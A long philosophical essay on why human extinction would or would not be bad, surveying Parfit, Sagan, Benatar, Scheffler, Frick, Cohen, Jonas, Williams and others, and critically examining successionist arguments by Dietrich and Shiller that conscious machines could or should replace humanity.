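Parfit believed that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He thought most people would say the opposite, and they are right if we count only the deaths. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only about six thousand years ago, which is about half a second if we represent that billion years as a day. Eighty million survivors could rebuild civilisation,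 and their descendants could live for the rest of the time the Earth is habitable.

The comparison assumes that the survivors would recover and that the future would be worth having. A war that left small groups to die out over a few centuries would also lose that future. Parfit noted that two very different groups would share his conclusion. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, while others care most about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world. The second group thinks the highest achievements are still to come. Their view is also a further-loss view, but it values achievements as well as welfare.

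The astronomer Carl Sagan had put a number on the loss a year earlier. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), he warned that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to endanger the whole species. He rejected the argument that the death of everyone would be only about ten times as bad as the death of several hundred million, because it ignored everyone who would have lived later. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he considered typical of a successful species. His total of about 500 trillion future people implies a constant population of about 5 billion, slightly more than were alive at the time.

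10,000,000 years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 lifetimes in succession

100,000 × 5,000,000,000 people = 500,000,000,000,000 people

That is 500 trillion people, or a million times as many as would die in a war that killed 500 million. The total depends heavily on the assumptions, falling to 50 trillion if humanity lasts only one million years and rising to 50 quadrillion if it lasts for Parfit's billion years. In each case, future people far outnumber those alive today.

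Sagan's figure counts lives, not welfare, so it measures what we would lose only if those lives would be good on the whole. If most of them would be miserable, the same multiplication would measure the suffering that extinction prevents. Someone who counts only welfare must also count the welfare of animals. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, many of them after short lives in cramped sheds. If that continued for ten million years, the animals' suffering might outweigh human happiness, though people may well stop farming this way long before then.

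Even if future lives would be good, counting them leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. If extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives, reducing its risk by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, would therefore choose that reduction over saving 400 million people from certain death. Pummer writes in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that total utilitarianism would require us to impose enormous burdens on everyone alive so that the far future contained 10<sup>40</sup> happy people instead of 10<sup>20</sup>.

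Parfit did not accept total utilitarianism, because it implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all have excellent lives. Maximising average welfare instead does not help, because the average might rise if every nation except the happiest died out. Parfit hoped that somebody would find a theory that avoided such results, and admitted that he had not. He was therefore more confident that losing the whole future would be terrible than he was in any theory of why. That is a reasonable position, since people can recognise a loss without being able to measure it, but it means nobody can treat Sagan's 500 trillion as a straightforward measure of how bad extinction would be.

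Pummer takes a more moderate position. He denies that we must create people just because they would be happy, but accepts that there is some moral reason to avoid extinction. These views are consistent because that reason might fall short of a duty, or might have nothing to do with adding happy people.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He based this on a difference between pleasure and pain:

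| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good, even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar thinks that existing is worse than never existing when it comes to pain, and no better when it comes to pleasure, because nobody is deprived of pleasure by never existing. If so, every life that contains any pain is worse than never existing. He accepted that this would be true even of a life that was blissful except for a single pinprick. It follows that people should stop having children, and that it would be better if humanity died out.

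Benatar argued that pleasure is good but gives existence no advantage over never existing. He defended this seemingly odd claim by comparing pleasure to a talent for recovering quickly from illness, which is good for someone who often falls ill but does not make them better off than someone who never falls ill. The comparison is not convincing, since we value quick recovery only because illness is bad, whereas we value friendship and music for more than the relief they bring.

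The leading objection is that Benatar has no good reason to treat the absence of pleasure and the absence of pain differently. He says the absence of pleasure in non-existence is not bad because nobody is deprived of it. By the same reasoning, the absence of pain should not be good, because nobody is relieved by it. If we treat both absences the same way, non-existence is neither good nor bad, and we have no reason to think that a happy life with one pinprick is worse than never existing.

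Benatar replied that only his version explains several things that most of us believe. We think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly, but not wrong to choose not to have a happy one. We pity people who suffer in a distant country, but when we hear of an uninhabited island, we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived there. But Narveson's account of how we break duties also explains the belief about having children, without requiring us to think that the absence of pain is good when nobody exists. Our reaction to the island has an even simpler explanation, which is that there is nobody there to pity. So these beliefs give Benatar's asymmetry little support.

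He also argued that most lives are much worse than the people living them think, because we forget our pains and get used to our disappointments. Whether he is right is a factual question that does not depend on the table, and further-loss theorists have to take it seriously. Someone who valued happiness as Sidgwick did, but thought that most lives contained more misery than happiness, would also conclude that an empty world would be better. Still, most people say they are glad to be alive. They may be mistaken, but it would take strong evidence to show that they are wrong about so much of their own experience.

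Few pro-extinctionists want anyone to kill people. Benatar distinguished killing-extinction from dying-extinction, in which people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally, and he accepted only dying-extinction. Because the last people might suffer badly without younger people to support them, he thought it might be permissible to create some new people so that the population fell gradually. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", has mainly environmental reasons.

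These limits are humane but hard to justify by adding up welfare. If ending humanity would prevent 500 trillion harmful lives, painlessly killing everyone alive would seem a small harm by comparison. A pro-extinctionist can reply that people have a right not to be killed, whatever good would come of it. That seems correct, but it means that their ethics involves more than comparing outcomes. A total utilitarian who refuses to sacrifice the living for the sake of the far future has to make the same concession.

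### Counting the welfare of machines

Equivalence theorists, further-loss theorists and pro-extinctionists can all reach their conclusions without giving any weight to *Homo sapiens* as a species. Narveson denied that the existence of the human race has a moral point as such, and Sidgwick valued humanity for the happiness it makes possible. A further-loss theorist can therefore agree that human extinction would be a great moral loss without thinking that the species has a purpose. But their reason is the welfare that would be lost, so it no longer supports that conclusion if other beings enjoy that welfare in our place.

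Suppose that everyone freely decides to have no more children, and that by then people have built conscious machines that enjoy their lives as much as we enjoy ours. Five billion exist at any one time, each lasts a hundred years, and their population continues for ten million years. Sagan's multiplication again gives 500 trillion lives. If those lives are as good as the human lives would have been, a total utilitarian will conclude that nothing has been lost. If there are ten times as many machines, the future is ten times as good on this view, and keeping the planet for ourselves would have been a mistake. The philosopher Derek Shiller has used this kind of reasoning to argue for replacement.

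If machines replaced humanity, an equivalence theorist would care only whether anyone suffered or died early during the change. Benatar could welcome the end of humanity, but he would have to oppose creating the machines, because his asymmetry applies to anything that can feel pain.

If the machines felt nothing, a further-loss theorist who counted only welfare would regard humanity's replacement as a catastrophe, however much the machines built or discovered. It may be very hard to tell whether a machine feels anything, so such a theorist would have good reason to be cautious. But that caution would disappear if we could be sure that the machines' lives were good. Someone who would still regret the end of humanity must value something other than the total amount of welfare, as Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick do when they argue that humanity itself is worth preserving.

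## The view that humanity itself is worth preserving

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them painfully and too soon. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference is whether others survive them, and asks why that matters. Parfit and Sagan pointed to the number of good lives still to come. Other philosophers have given answers that would still apply if machines could enjoy just as many good lives. Some argue that what we do now depends on there being later generations, or that humanity is something valuable that we should preserve. Others defend loyalty to our own kind.

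### If nobody came after us

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, later published as *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asked his audience to imagine that each of them would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He used "the afterlife" to mean other people continuing to live after we die.

Scheffler thought that hardly anyone would be indifferent to the destruction, even though they would not be there to see it. He also thought that few people would try to work out whether it was a good thing overall by weighing the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and injustice. He concluded that we care about more than our own experiences and bringing about the best consequences. We also want the particular things we value to last.

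He argued that the news would change how people lived. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and most of its benefit would go to people not yet born. Scientists work on it knowing they may die first, but they might well stop if they knew that everyone else would soon be dead too. People would also put less effort into political campaigns, new buildings and keeping traditions alive, and fewer would want children.

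Much of the horror in this case comes from the early deaths of people we love, so Scheffler also used one in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. People lose interest in almost everything, including sex. Scheffler assumed only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and see less reason to pursue them. He called this assumption the afterlife conjecture.

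If the conjecture is true, we are less selfish than we tend to think. We would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, but we don't regard it as one that everyone now alive will die before very long. Scheffler argued that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers therefore matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

One objection is that we have always known we will die, whereas the people in the novel have had a terrible shock. Scheffler doubted that this was the whole explanation, because he thought people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. That is plausible, but nobody has observed such people.

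Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought many things would keep their value, such as music, friendship and relief from pain. This seems right for much of human life. The value of a hospice nurse's work does not depend on what happens in the next century. Susan Wolf, another commentator, suggested that people might recover from their first despair and find purpose in looking after each other.

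Reviewing *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston raised a different problem and compared life as Scheffler describes it to a Ponzi scheme. Humanity will die out eventually. If the last generation's lives lack value because nobody follows, and every generation needs a valuable successor, then the lives of the generation before the last lack value too, and so on back to us. But Scheffler's conjecture does not imply this. It concerns how people would react to an imminent end, and most projects need only a long future, not an endless one. A cure for cancer in 2080 would be worth having even if humanity died out a million years later. Scheffler discussed a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, which is funny because the end of the universe is no reason to skip homework.

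An equivalence theorist could accept the whole conjecture and count the despair of the last generation as part of the harm of dying out. On that view, a drug that kept everyone cheerful would solve much of the problem. Scheffler would reply that the drug would not restore what people were despairing about. This is a good reply, but it shows only that humanity's survival matters to people, not that they are right to care about it so much.

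Machines could supply some of what Scheffler thinks we want from the future. He says that people hope to have a place in it through those who remember them and share their values, so that dying is "more like a party one had to leave early". Machines that continued our research and argued about our novels might partly satisfy that hope, while machines with no interest in us would not. But some projects need human beneficiaries. If machines replaced us, a cancer researcher would not feel that her work had succeeded just because machines cannot get cancer. Scheffler's argument is therefore strongest as a case for preserving human projects and traditions, and for preserving *Homo sapiens* where those depend on it.

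### Frick on keeping humanity going

Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that people are right to want humanity to survive because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He points to its capacities for language, rational thought and moral concern, its art, music and science, and its sense of its own history. He thinks the fitting response to something so valuable is to sustain it.

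This view differs from wanting as many happy people as possible. Suppose that in one history ten trillion happy people live at the same time, spread over many planets, and leave no children. In another, each of a thousand generations has ten billion happy people. Both histories contain ten trillion lives, so if those lives are equally happy, a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other. Frick can say that the second is better because humanity lasts much longer. He also avoids implying that people today ought to have large families, since we can cherish humanity without wanting there to be more people.

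Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument seems to switch between humanity and individual humans. We cannot have more than one humanity, so he must mean that valuing humans does not commit us to making more of them. But humans die, and if nobody has children, humanity ends. The Great Sphinx can last without new sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die.

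The forest comparison seems to help Frick. Someone who values an old forest has a reason to let seedlings grow in it, but not to plant a second forest or fit in as many trees as possible. Similarly, someone who values humanity has a reason to want some people to have children. Finneron-Burns points out that it is hard to say how many people humanity needs, but we can want a forest to survive without knowing how many trees make one. A more troubling implication is that people would be creating children partly for humanity's sake. That would be objectionable if the children's lives were likely to be bad, or if anyone forced women to bear them. It does not seem objectionable when parents want a child and are also glad that their people will continue.

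Frick says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". Owen Clifton's work helps to show why this gives him an advantage over total utilitarians. In the abstract of a paper announced by Queen's University, Clifton notes that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, the total is one trillion. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, the total is two trillion. Yet losing the first future seems far worse than losing the second.

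Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that valuing humanity itself as well as people's welfare also creates conflicts between the two. For example, suppose humanity could last for two million years with decent lives, or for one million with lives so good that the total welfare was slightly higher. Frick would have to say how much extra welfare is worth a million years of humanity's existence. Fanciullo thinks that views like Frick's cannot resolve such conflicts plausibly. He concludes that we should appeal only to the welfare of future lives, though he grants that the other views seem more plausible at first.

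This difficulty is real but familiar. A city that funds both a hospital and a museum has no formula for comparing them, but that does not show that only health matters. The simpler view also faces hard choices, since it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion if it just adds up everyone's welfare.

It is less clear how Frick's argument applies to machines, because they might have all the capacities he admires. He imagines that each generation of humans starts from nothing, with no knowledge that earlier generations existed. *Homo sapiens* would survive, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. If shared memory matters that much, machines that inherited our history might preserve more of humanity than those humans would. The machines would still have to continue the same humanity and not merely resemble it, just as a perfect copy of the Sphinx in another desert would not be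 the Sphinx.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), a socialist political philosopher at Oxford, defends in *Rescuing conservatism* what he describes as a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He felt this way about an eraser he had used for forty-six years. It had started as a cube and become dingy and nearly round, but he would have hated to lose it, even if someone had given him a new one of exactly the same shape and colour. He did not think we should conserve injustice, because the bias applies only to things that have value.

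*Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection that contains the paper, sets out Cohen's three grounds for this bias. Some things have personal value because of their relationship to someone, as the eraser had for Cohen. Others have particular value, meaning anyone can appreciate them as the particular valuable things they are. An art lover would not burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, even if she had no personal connection with either. Finally, Cohen thought we should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to improve.

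Suppose that engineers could build machines that were wiser, kinder and happier than people, but only if humanity gave up its place to them. Someone who wants to maximise value would accept this trade. On Cohen's view, we could reasonably refuse it while admitting that the machines were better in all these ways. If humanity is itself valuable, destroying it to make something better would treat it as a mere container for value. Few people would treat a friend this way by replacing them with someone funnier.

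Cohen's bias can be outweighed, but he gave no rule for how much better a replacement would have to be. This is a limitation, though friendship has no such rule either. The bias also allows for change. Humanity can keep its character while all its members come and go, just as a college can over centuries of changing students and teachers.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of Cohen's intuition and favours one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name recalls person-affecting views in ethics, which judge an outcome by whether it is better or worse for particular people. If the explanation requires that destruction be bad for the thing destroyed, it is easier to apply to a person than to humanity as a whole. Humanity could go extinct after everyone had lived a full life, with nobody destroyed. This would be a loss for humanity only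 if humanity has a good of its own, which is doubtful for the same reasons as it is for a species of squirrel. Cohen's concept of particular value avoids this problem, since a painting can be worth keeping although nothing is good or bad for it.

Cohen's view protects *Homo sapiens* more directly than Frick's does, because a conservative wants to keep humanity as it exists now, which is a biological species with a culture. But it protects us because we are already here. If conscious machines had replaced us a thousand years ago and built something valuable, a conservative among them would have the same reason to oppose replacing them with humans.

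### Responsibility and unfinished business

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that we have an unconditional duty to ensure that humanity continues. Modern technology had given people the power to destroy the conditions of human life, and he thought earlier ethics was inadequate for this because it dealt mainly with how people treat their contemporaries.

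As far as we know, only human beings can take responsibility for what they do. Jonas called humanity the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world, so if humanity disappeared, morality would disappear with it. He concluded that our first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible. In his view, we owe this to the idea of humanity and not to future individuals, who cannot have a right to exist. He thought that a person may risk their own life, and perhaps end it, but that nobody may risk humanity's existence, however great the possible gain.

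A critic could ask why the world needs responsible beings if nobody is left for them to be responsible for. A town needs a doctor only while people live there. Animals would remain, but on the whole people threaten them more than our absence would. Jonas answered that the capacity for responsibility is good in itself. He supported this with a theory that nature contains real purposes and that having purposes is better than not having them. This theory faces the same difficulties as other attempts to find values in biology. Someone can reject it and still share his sense that a universe in which nobody can tell right from wrong would lack something important.

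If machines could be morally responsible for their actions, morality could continue to exist through them, and the core of Jonas's argument would apply to them too. His stated reason for valuing humanity does not require human bodies, although he wanted what he called genuine human life to continue and was wary of people redesigning human nature. A machine that followed moral rules without understanding them would not be enough, because it would not be responsible for what it did.

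Jonathan Knutzen gives a different reason in "Unfinished Business" (2023), developing a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, whereas humans have gone from gathering food to splitting atoms and reading their own genes in a very short time. Knutzen suggests that certain further achievements, perhaps a complete theory of physics or a just world, would make human history as a whole more meaningful, and that extinction would be bad because it would cut that history short.

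In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if meaning in humanity's history works as it does in a person's life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. The comparison is not straightforward. We regret that Schubert left a symphony unfinished, but nobody thinks his life needed another symphony to be meaningful. Humanity may already have done enough for its history to be meaningful. If so, extinction would deprive it of further achievements without making that history pointless.

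Knutzen's reason would also weaken as people completed the important business. If they established a just world and finished physics, it is not obvious why they should continue for another million years. Further lives might be happy, but that is a different reason. Some of the work could pass to machines before then. If machines completed our physics, they would still be continuing what Newton and Einstein began. But if one group of people owes another an apology for slavery, machines cannot make that apology on their behalf.

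### Attachments between generations

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) doubts that any reason of this general kind explains why extinction should come later instead of sooner. Humanity will end at some point, and he argues that exactly when does not matter from an impersonal standpoint, which gives no special weight to any time or person. It may be good that white rhinos exist, but this does not seem to require that there be as many as possible. If more rhinos at one time would not improve the world, it is not obvious why more rhinos spread over a longer time would.

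This conclusion may seem too quick, since it matters a great deal whether a woman dies at twenty or at eighty, even though everyone dies eventually. But the longer life is better for her, and Lenman can deny that anything similar is true of humanity. Whether his conclusion is right depends on Frick's claim that humanity is itself valuable. If it is, wanting it to last makes sense in the same way as wanting to preserve a cathedral, even though the cathedral gains nothing from another century and will fall down one day.

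Lenman thinks people have good reasons to avoid extinction, which he finds in their own lives. Parents love their children and want them to have children if they wish to, and people hope that someone will take over their work and look after them in old age. Those children will have similar hopes, so each generation has reason to want a next one. Other concerns can outweigh the desire for successors, and Lenman thinks it would be wrong to bring many people into the world knowing that they would suffer.

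Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, in this case the last few generations. He accepts that there may be impartial reasons as well, but expects them eventually to favour ending the species. For example, it might become kinder to stop as the universe becomes less hospitable. Our distant descendants might then face a tragic choice between what they owed to one another and what would be best overall.

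These arguments give a reason to preserve *Homo sapiens* only while people are mainly attached to other humans. Suppose that over several centuries people came to regard machines as their children, raised them at home and left them their property, while fewer and fewer people had biological children. The last humans might die content that they had successors. Lenman's account would give them no reason to think they had made a mistake, unless the machines merely imitated the affection people felt for them.

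### Loyalty to one's own kind

Bernard Williams defended a more direct kind of partiality in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He accepted that human beings may have no importance from the point of view of the universe, but he did not think this made them unimportant, because the universe has no point of view. Things matter to someone, and human beings matter to us. He thought that a stranger's being human is a good enough reason to rescue her, and that we do not need to show that she has some property that matters from the universe's point of view.

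Williams tested this with a story in which benevolent, fair and well-informed aliens come to Earth, study our history and decide that things will never go well here until they remove us. Someone who believed in strict impartiality might have to consider helping them. Williams thought the right question to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

The story is effective partly because the aliens intend to get rid of people against their will, which would be wrong on many other views. A peaceful offer would test species loyalty better. If the aliens proposed that we have no more children and leave the planet to them, on Williams's view we could still refuse simply because we want human life to go on. On most impartial theories, we would first have to check whether the aliens would use the planet better.

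Nicholas Agar made a related argument in *Humanity's End* (2010), which opposes radical enhancement, or raising people's abilities far beyond anything now possible. He thinks some values are relative to a species, so that members of one species can properly value an experience that would be worthless to members of another. For example, running a marathon is an achievement because human legs and lungs make it hard, but a being that could run all day at the speed of a train would have no reason to be proud of finishing one. He argues that humans have reason to keep the lives they value as humans, and that radical enhancement would cut people off from much of what gives those lives meaning. He does not claim that the enhanced being's life would be worse by its own standards.

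This explains how someone can turn down a life that they would prefer once they were living it. But people often come to value things that they could not appreciate before. A six-year-old may find romantic love disgusting and think that adults have forgotten how to play, but we do not conclude that she should stay six. Agar can reply that growing up is part of a human life, whereas turning into another sort of creature is not. That reply works only if our values stop applying at the boundary of the species, and there is little reason to expect that they do. An enhanced person who could no longer have children with ordinary humans might still enjoy marathons, and a person with a few changes to the brain might stop caring about them.

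Of these thinkers, Agar comes closest to arguing that *Homo sapiens* itself should be preserved. Williams also speaks of human beings, but his argument is about the beings we recognise as ours, and he gives no reason why that group must always match the biological species.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, compares humanity to a family in her 2025 post "Why I am not a successionist". A successionist thinks it would be acceptable or good for suitable artificial beings to replace humanity. Panickssery objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to other people with similar qualities. She would not sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She says successionists often ask her why value should depend on having a biological human body. She agrees that defining value that way would be hard to justify, but says her objection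 doesn't rely on it.

She does not want human beings to stay the same for ever. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the one before and approved of the next, as roughly happened when our ape ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be admirable, but they would replace the chimpanzees rather than descend from them.

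Panickssery even thinks it might be acceptable for a computer to simulate her family's evolution at great speed, and for their descendants to come out and repopulate the world. The initial copies of the family would have to be accurate, and every person in between would need to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not just for the grandchildren they might produce. So her view protects a line of descendants, some of whom might not be *Homo sapiens* or even biological. It excludes machines that people build separately and then hand the world to, even if those machines admire us.

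The comparison with a family shows that a preference can be reasonable without being impartial. But families also adopt children and love them as much as any others. If people could adopt a machine in the same sense, descent would matter less than Panickssery suggests. She also says that biology hardwired her preference. One reader replied that people have a hardwired desire to hurt their opponents too, which they are right to resist. This is a fair objection to defending a preference by its origin. A better defence is that loving one's family makes life richer and usually harms nobody, whereas people who act on a desire to hurt others intend to harm them.

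### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that favouring the interests of one's own species merely because it is one's own is a prejudice, speciesism, which he compared to racism. If a pig and a child feel equal pain, he thinks the pig's pain matters just as much. Julian Savulescu criticised Williams on similar grounds in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009), arguing that what we owe a being depends on its capacities and not on its species. If so, we would have moral obligations to a machine that could think, feel and make plans, whatever it was made of.

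Williams thought that the comparison with racism fails. Racists usually feel a need to justify themselves by claiming that the people they mistreat are stupid or dangerous, and these claims are false. By contrast, "she's a human being" is not shorthand for a claim about her intelligence. Many racists do justify themselves in this way, but others have openly said that they are loyal to their own race and need no other reason. Williams therefore needs to explain why loyalty to the species is acceptable and loyalty to a race is not, and he can't do this just by pointing out that people treat "she's a human being" as a complete reason.

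Singer also replied to Williams, pointing out that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters feel like traitors. He thought we should ask what is right instead. This is a serious objection to using the question to end an argument. Someone who hid a member of a persecuted minority did the right thing, even though her neighbours might have thought she was on the wrong side.

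A defender of loyalty can make the more limited claim that people may perhaps favour the continuation of humanity, but may not torture or enslave conscious machines. Similarly, parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child for an organ their own child needs. Singer's example of the pig concerns how we treat a being that already exists and can suffer, so it does not show that we must create beings who would replace us. If we never build the machines, no machine has a complaint. A total utilitarian would still object that the world contains less happiness than it could, but that objection depends on a duty to create happy beings and would apply even to someone with no preference for humans.

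The view that only capacities matter has problems of its own. A newborn baby and a person with advanced dementia can do less than many adults and some animals, yet most people think they have a full claim to care. Singer has largely accepted the unwelcome implications, and many people see this as a reason to reject his view. Loyalty to human beings easily explains why a hospital should treat such patients as well as anyone else. If greater capacities brought a stronger moral claim, sufficiently advanced machines might also have a stronger claim than any of us. Savulescu's critics can reasonably ask whether he would give up the last place in a lifeboat to such a machine.

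But there are reasons to protect the baby and the patient with dementia that do not depend on a general preference for *Homo sapiens*. Both can feel pain and comfort, other people love them, and a society that ranked its members by intelligence would be frightening to live in. These reasons also suggest how people should treat a machine that could suffer and had friends, even if those people had every right to decide not to build a successor to humanity.

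## The view that artificial successors could carry on what matters

Successionists accept that *Homo sapiens* would end if artificial beings replaced it, but they think those beings could carry on whatever made humanity valuable. Some say that was happiness or moral goodness, while others say it was intelligence.

### From Butler to Dietrich

In 1863, Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Seeing how quickly machines had improved, he predicted that they would one day be to us what we are to horses and dogs. He thought they might treat us quite well, since we would be useful to them. Butler was at least half joking, but he did not recommend this future, and he ended the letter by urging everyone who wished their species well to destroy every machine.

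By the 1980s, some researchers welcomed the idea of artificial successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would outgrow us. He described them as our offspring and as "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage that the AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Scientific American* in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children."

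The comparison is comforting because parents usually hope that their children will outlive them. But when that happens, nothing ends except the parents' own lives, whereas Moravec's machines might be the last children anyone had. (In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson claims that AIs are our descendants literally, which is a separate question.)

Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), went further and argued that we have a moral duty to build our replacements. He wrote that people are causing a mass extinction of other species and treat each other terribly. He thought that evolution was largely responsible for some of the worst of this behavior, including rape and the abuse of stepchildren, so education would not cure it. But he thought art and science were worth preserving, so he proposed that we build machines with only our good qualities, "Homo sapiens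 2.0", and then let ourselves die out.

Dietrich's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Biologists still dispute whether rape is an adaptation, and the great majority of stepfathers never harm a child. Behaviour with evolutionary roots can also respond to laws and upbringing. Historians estimate that the murder rate in western Europe is now less than a tenth of what it was in the late Middle Ages, though human genes have hardly changed since. He also gives no good reason for humans to leave once the machines exist. If the machines were as wise and kind as he hoped, they could presumably help us behave better.

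Dietrich considered the objection that such reasonable machines would never feel awe. People worshipped the Sun for thousands of years before learning that it runs on nuclear fusion, but the machines would know this from the start. If nothing seemed mysterious to them, they might produce no art or profound science. He replied that they would still have philosophy. For instance, they would be unable to explain their own consciousness and would wonder why such problems never go away. He set aside a simpler reply as minor, namely that understanding something need not stop anyone from marvelling at it, just as astronomers know how stars burn and still enjoy looking at them.

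### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gave a more careful argument, based on how well people's lives go rather than on their bad behavior.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural minds that we want them to have, including consciousness, love and artistic insight.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
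3. If the cost to us is "comparatively low", we should make the lives of later generations much better when we can, even if different beings will exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and we could produce better lives by spending them on artificial beings than on humans.
5. So once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and make more efficient use of resources, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and devote the resources to them.

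Shiller calls the third step the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. The first two steps are assumptions, and he admits that the possibility of conscious machines is the most controversial part. He argues briefly that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine with the right structure would act as we do, and that we already credit animals with experiences when similar processes make them behave like us. He supports the second assumption by pointing out that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy, but a designer could choose differently.

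To defend the third step, Shiller starts with the widely accepted principle that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit. Shiller thinks the wrong must be that we choose a lower level of well-being for whoever comes to exist, because Parfit's non-identity problem rules out saying that we make particular future people worse off. He argues that if we have a reason not to choose a lower level, we also have a reason to choose a higher one.

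He adds that almost any policy with large effects on the future will do both good and harm. If only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any policy.

This argument does not require total utilitarianism. Someone will use the Earth's resources after us, and the principle concerns how well they will live. A person who sees no duty to create happy beings could still think that any beings we create should have the best lives possible. Shiller compares his conclusion to Savulescu's view that parents should choose the child likely to have the best life, out of the children they could have. Shiller thinks the same reasoning applies if that child would be artificial.

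Shiller claims that replacing ourselves with artificial successors would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. He leaves open whether we have an obligation to do it, since people may have a right to biological children. He does not want anyone to impose extinction on people or commit suicide. Each human generation could be much smaller than the last, or one generation could raise only artificial children, who would keep the last humans company.

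Much depends on what counts as a "comparatively low" cost. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to universal infertility, losing the human future would be a very high cost to the people then alive, and the Future Beneficence Principle would not require them to accept it. Even if our attachment to our species is a bias like favouring one's own race or sex, as Shiller believes, the grief it caused would still count as a cost.

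### Imperfection, enhancement and diversity

Shiller replies to three objections. One is that our imperfections make life better, because achievements that come easily bring little satisfaction. He agrees that a good life may need obstacles, but says that designers could include them, even eventual death or a few failures in love if those are good for a creature. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had already given us the ideal amount of misery.

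This is a good reply to anyone who thinks all human suffering is for the best. But an artificial being might feel cheated if it learned that an engineer had chosen its heartbreaks for its own good.

The second objection is that we could improve human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller answers that starting again would probably be easier, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and our faults have complicated causes in genes and upbringing. Even if medicine could perfect us, he says, we would still need farmland and living space, and more efficient beings could do more with the same resources.

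If perfected humans lived as well as the machines, the machines' efficiency would allow more of them to exist without making any of their lives better. That is a reason to replace us only if we ought to create as many happy beings as we can, and the Future Beneficence Principle does not require that. Efficiency could still matter because using less land would do less damage to the environment.

The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, and that people have destroyed much natural diversity. It may also be unfair to create beings with worse lives just for variety. If we still want some humans, he says, we could keep a token number in small communities.

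With this concession, *Homo sapiens* would no longer go extinct. It would survive as Père David's deer did in its English park, for as long as the owners wanted it there. Shiller also suggests that machines could leave much of the Earth to return to nature. This would be impossible if we also replaced all animal life, yet he says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should, because wild animals suffer so much.

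Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, concluding that at least one of its assumptions must be false because replacement is unacceptable. They could deny that we can create conscious machines, or that we could ever know we had. Shiller finds this reasonable but risky, since a better understanding of the mind might prove them wrong. They could say that we owe little to future generations, which he considers extreme. Or they could say that human value is hard to replace. He suspects that people who say this are praising naturalness, and he sees no good reason to treat that as a supreme value.

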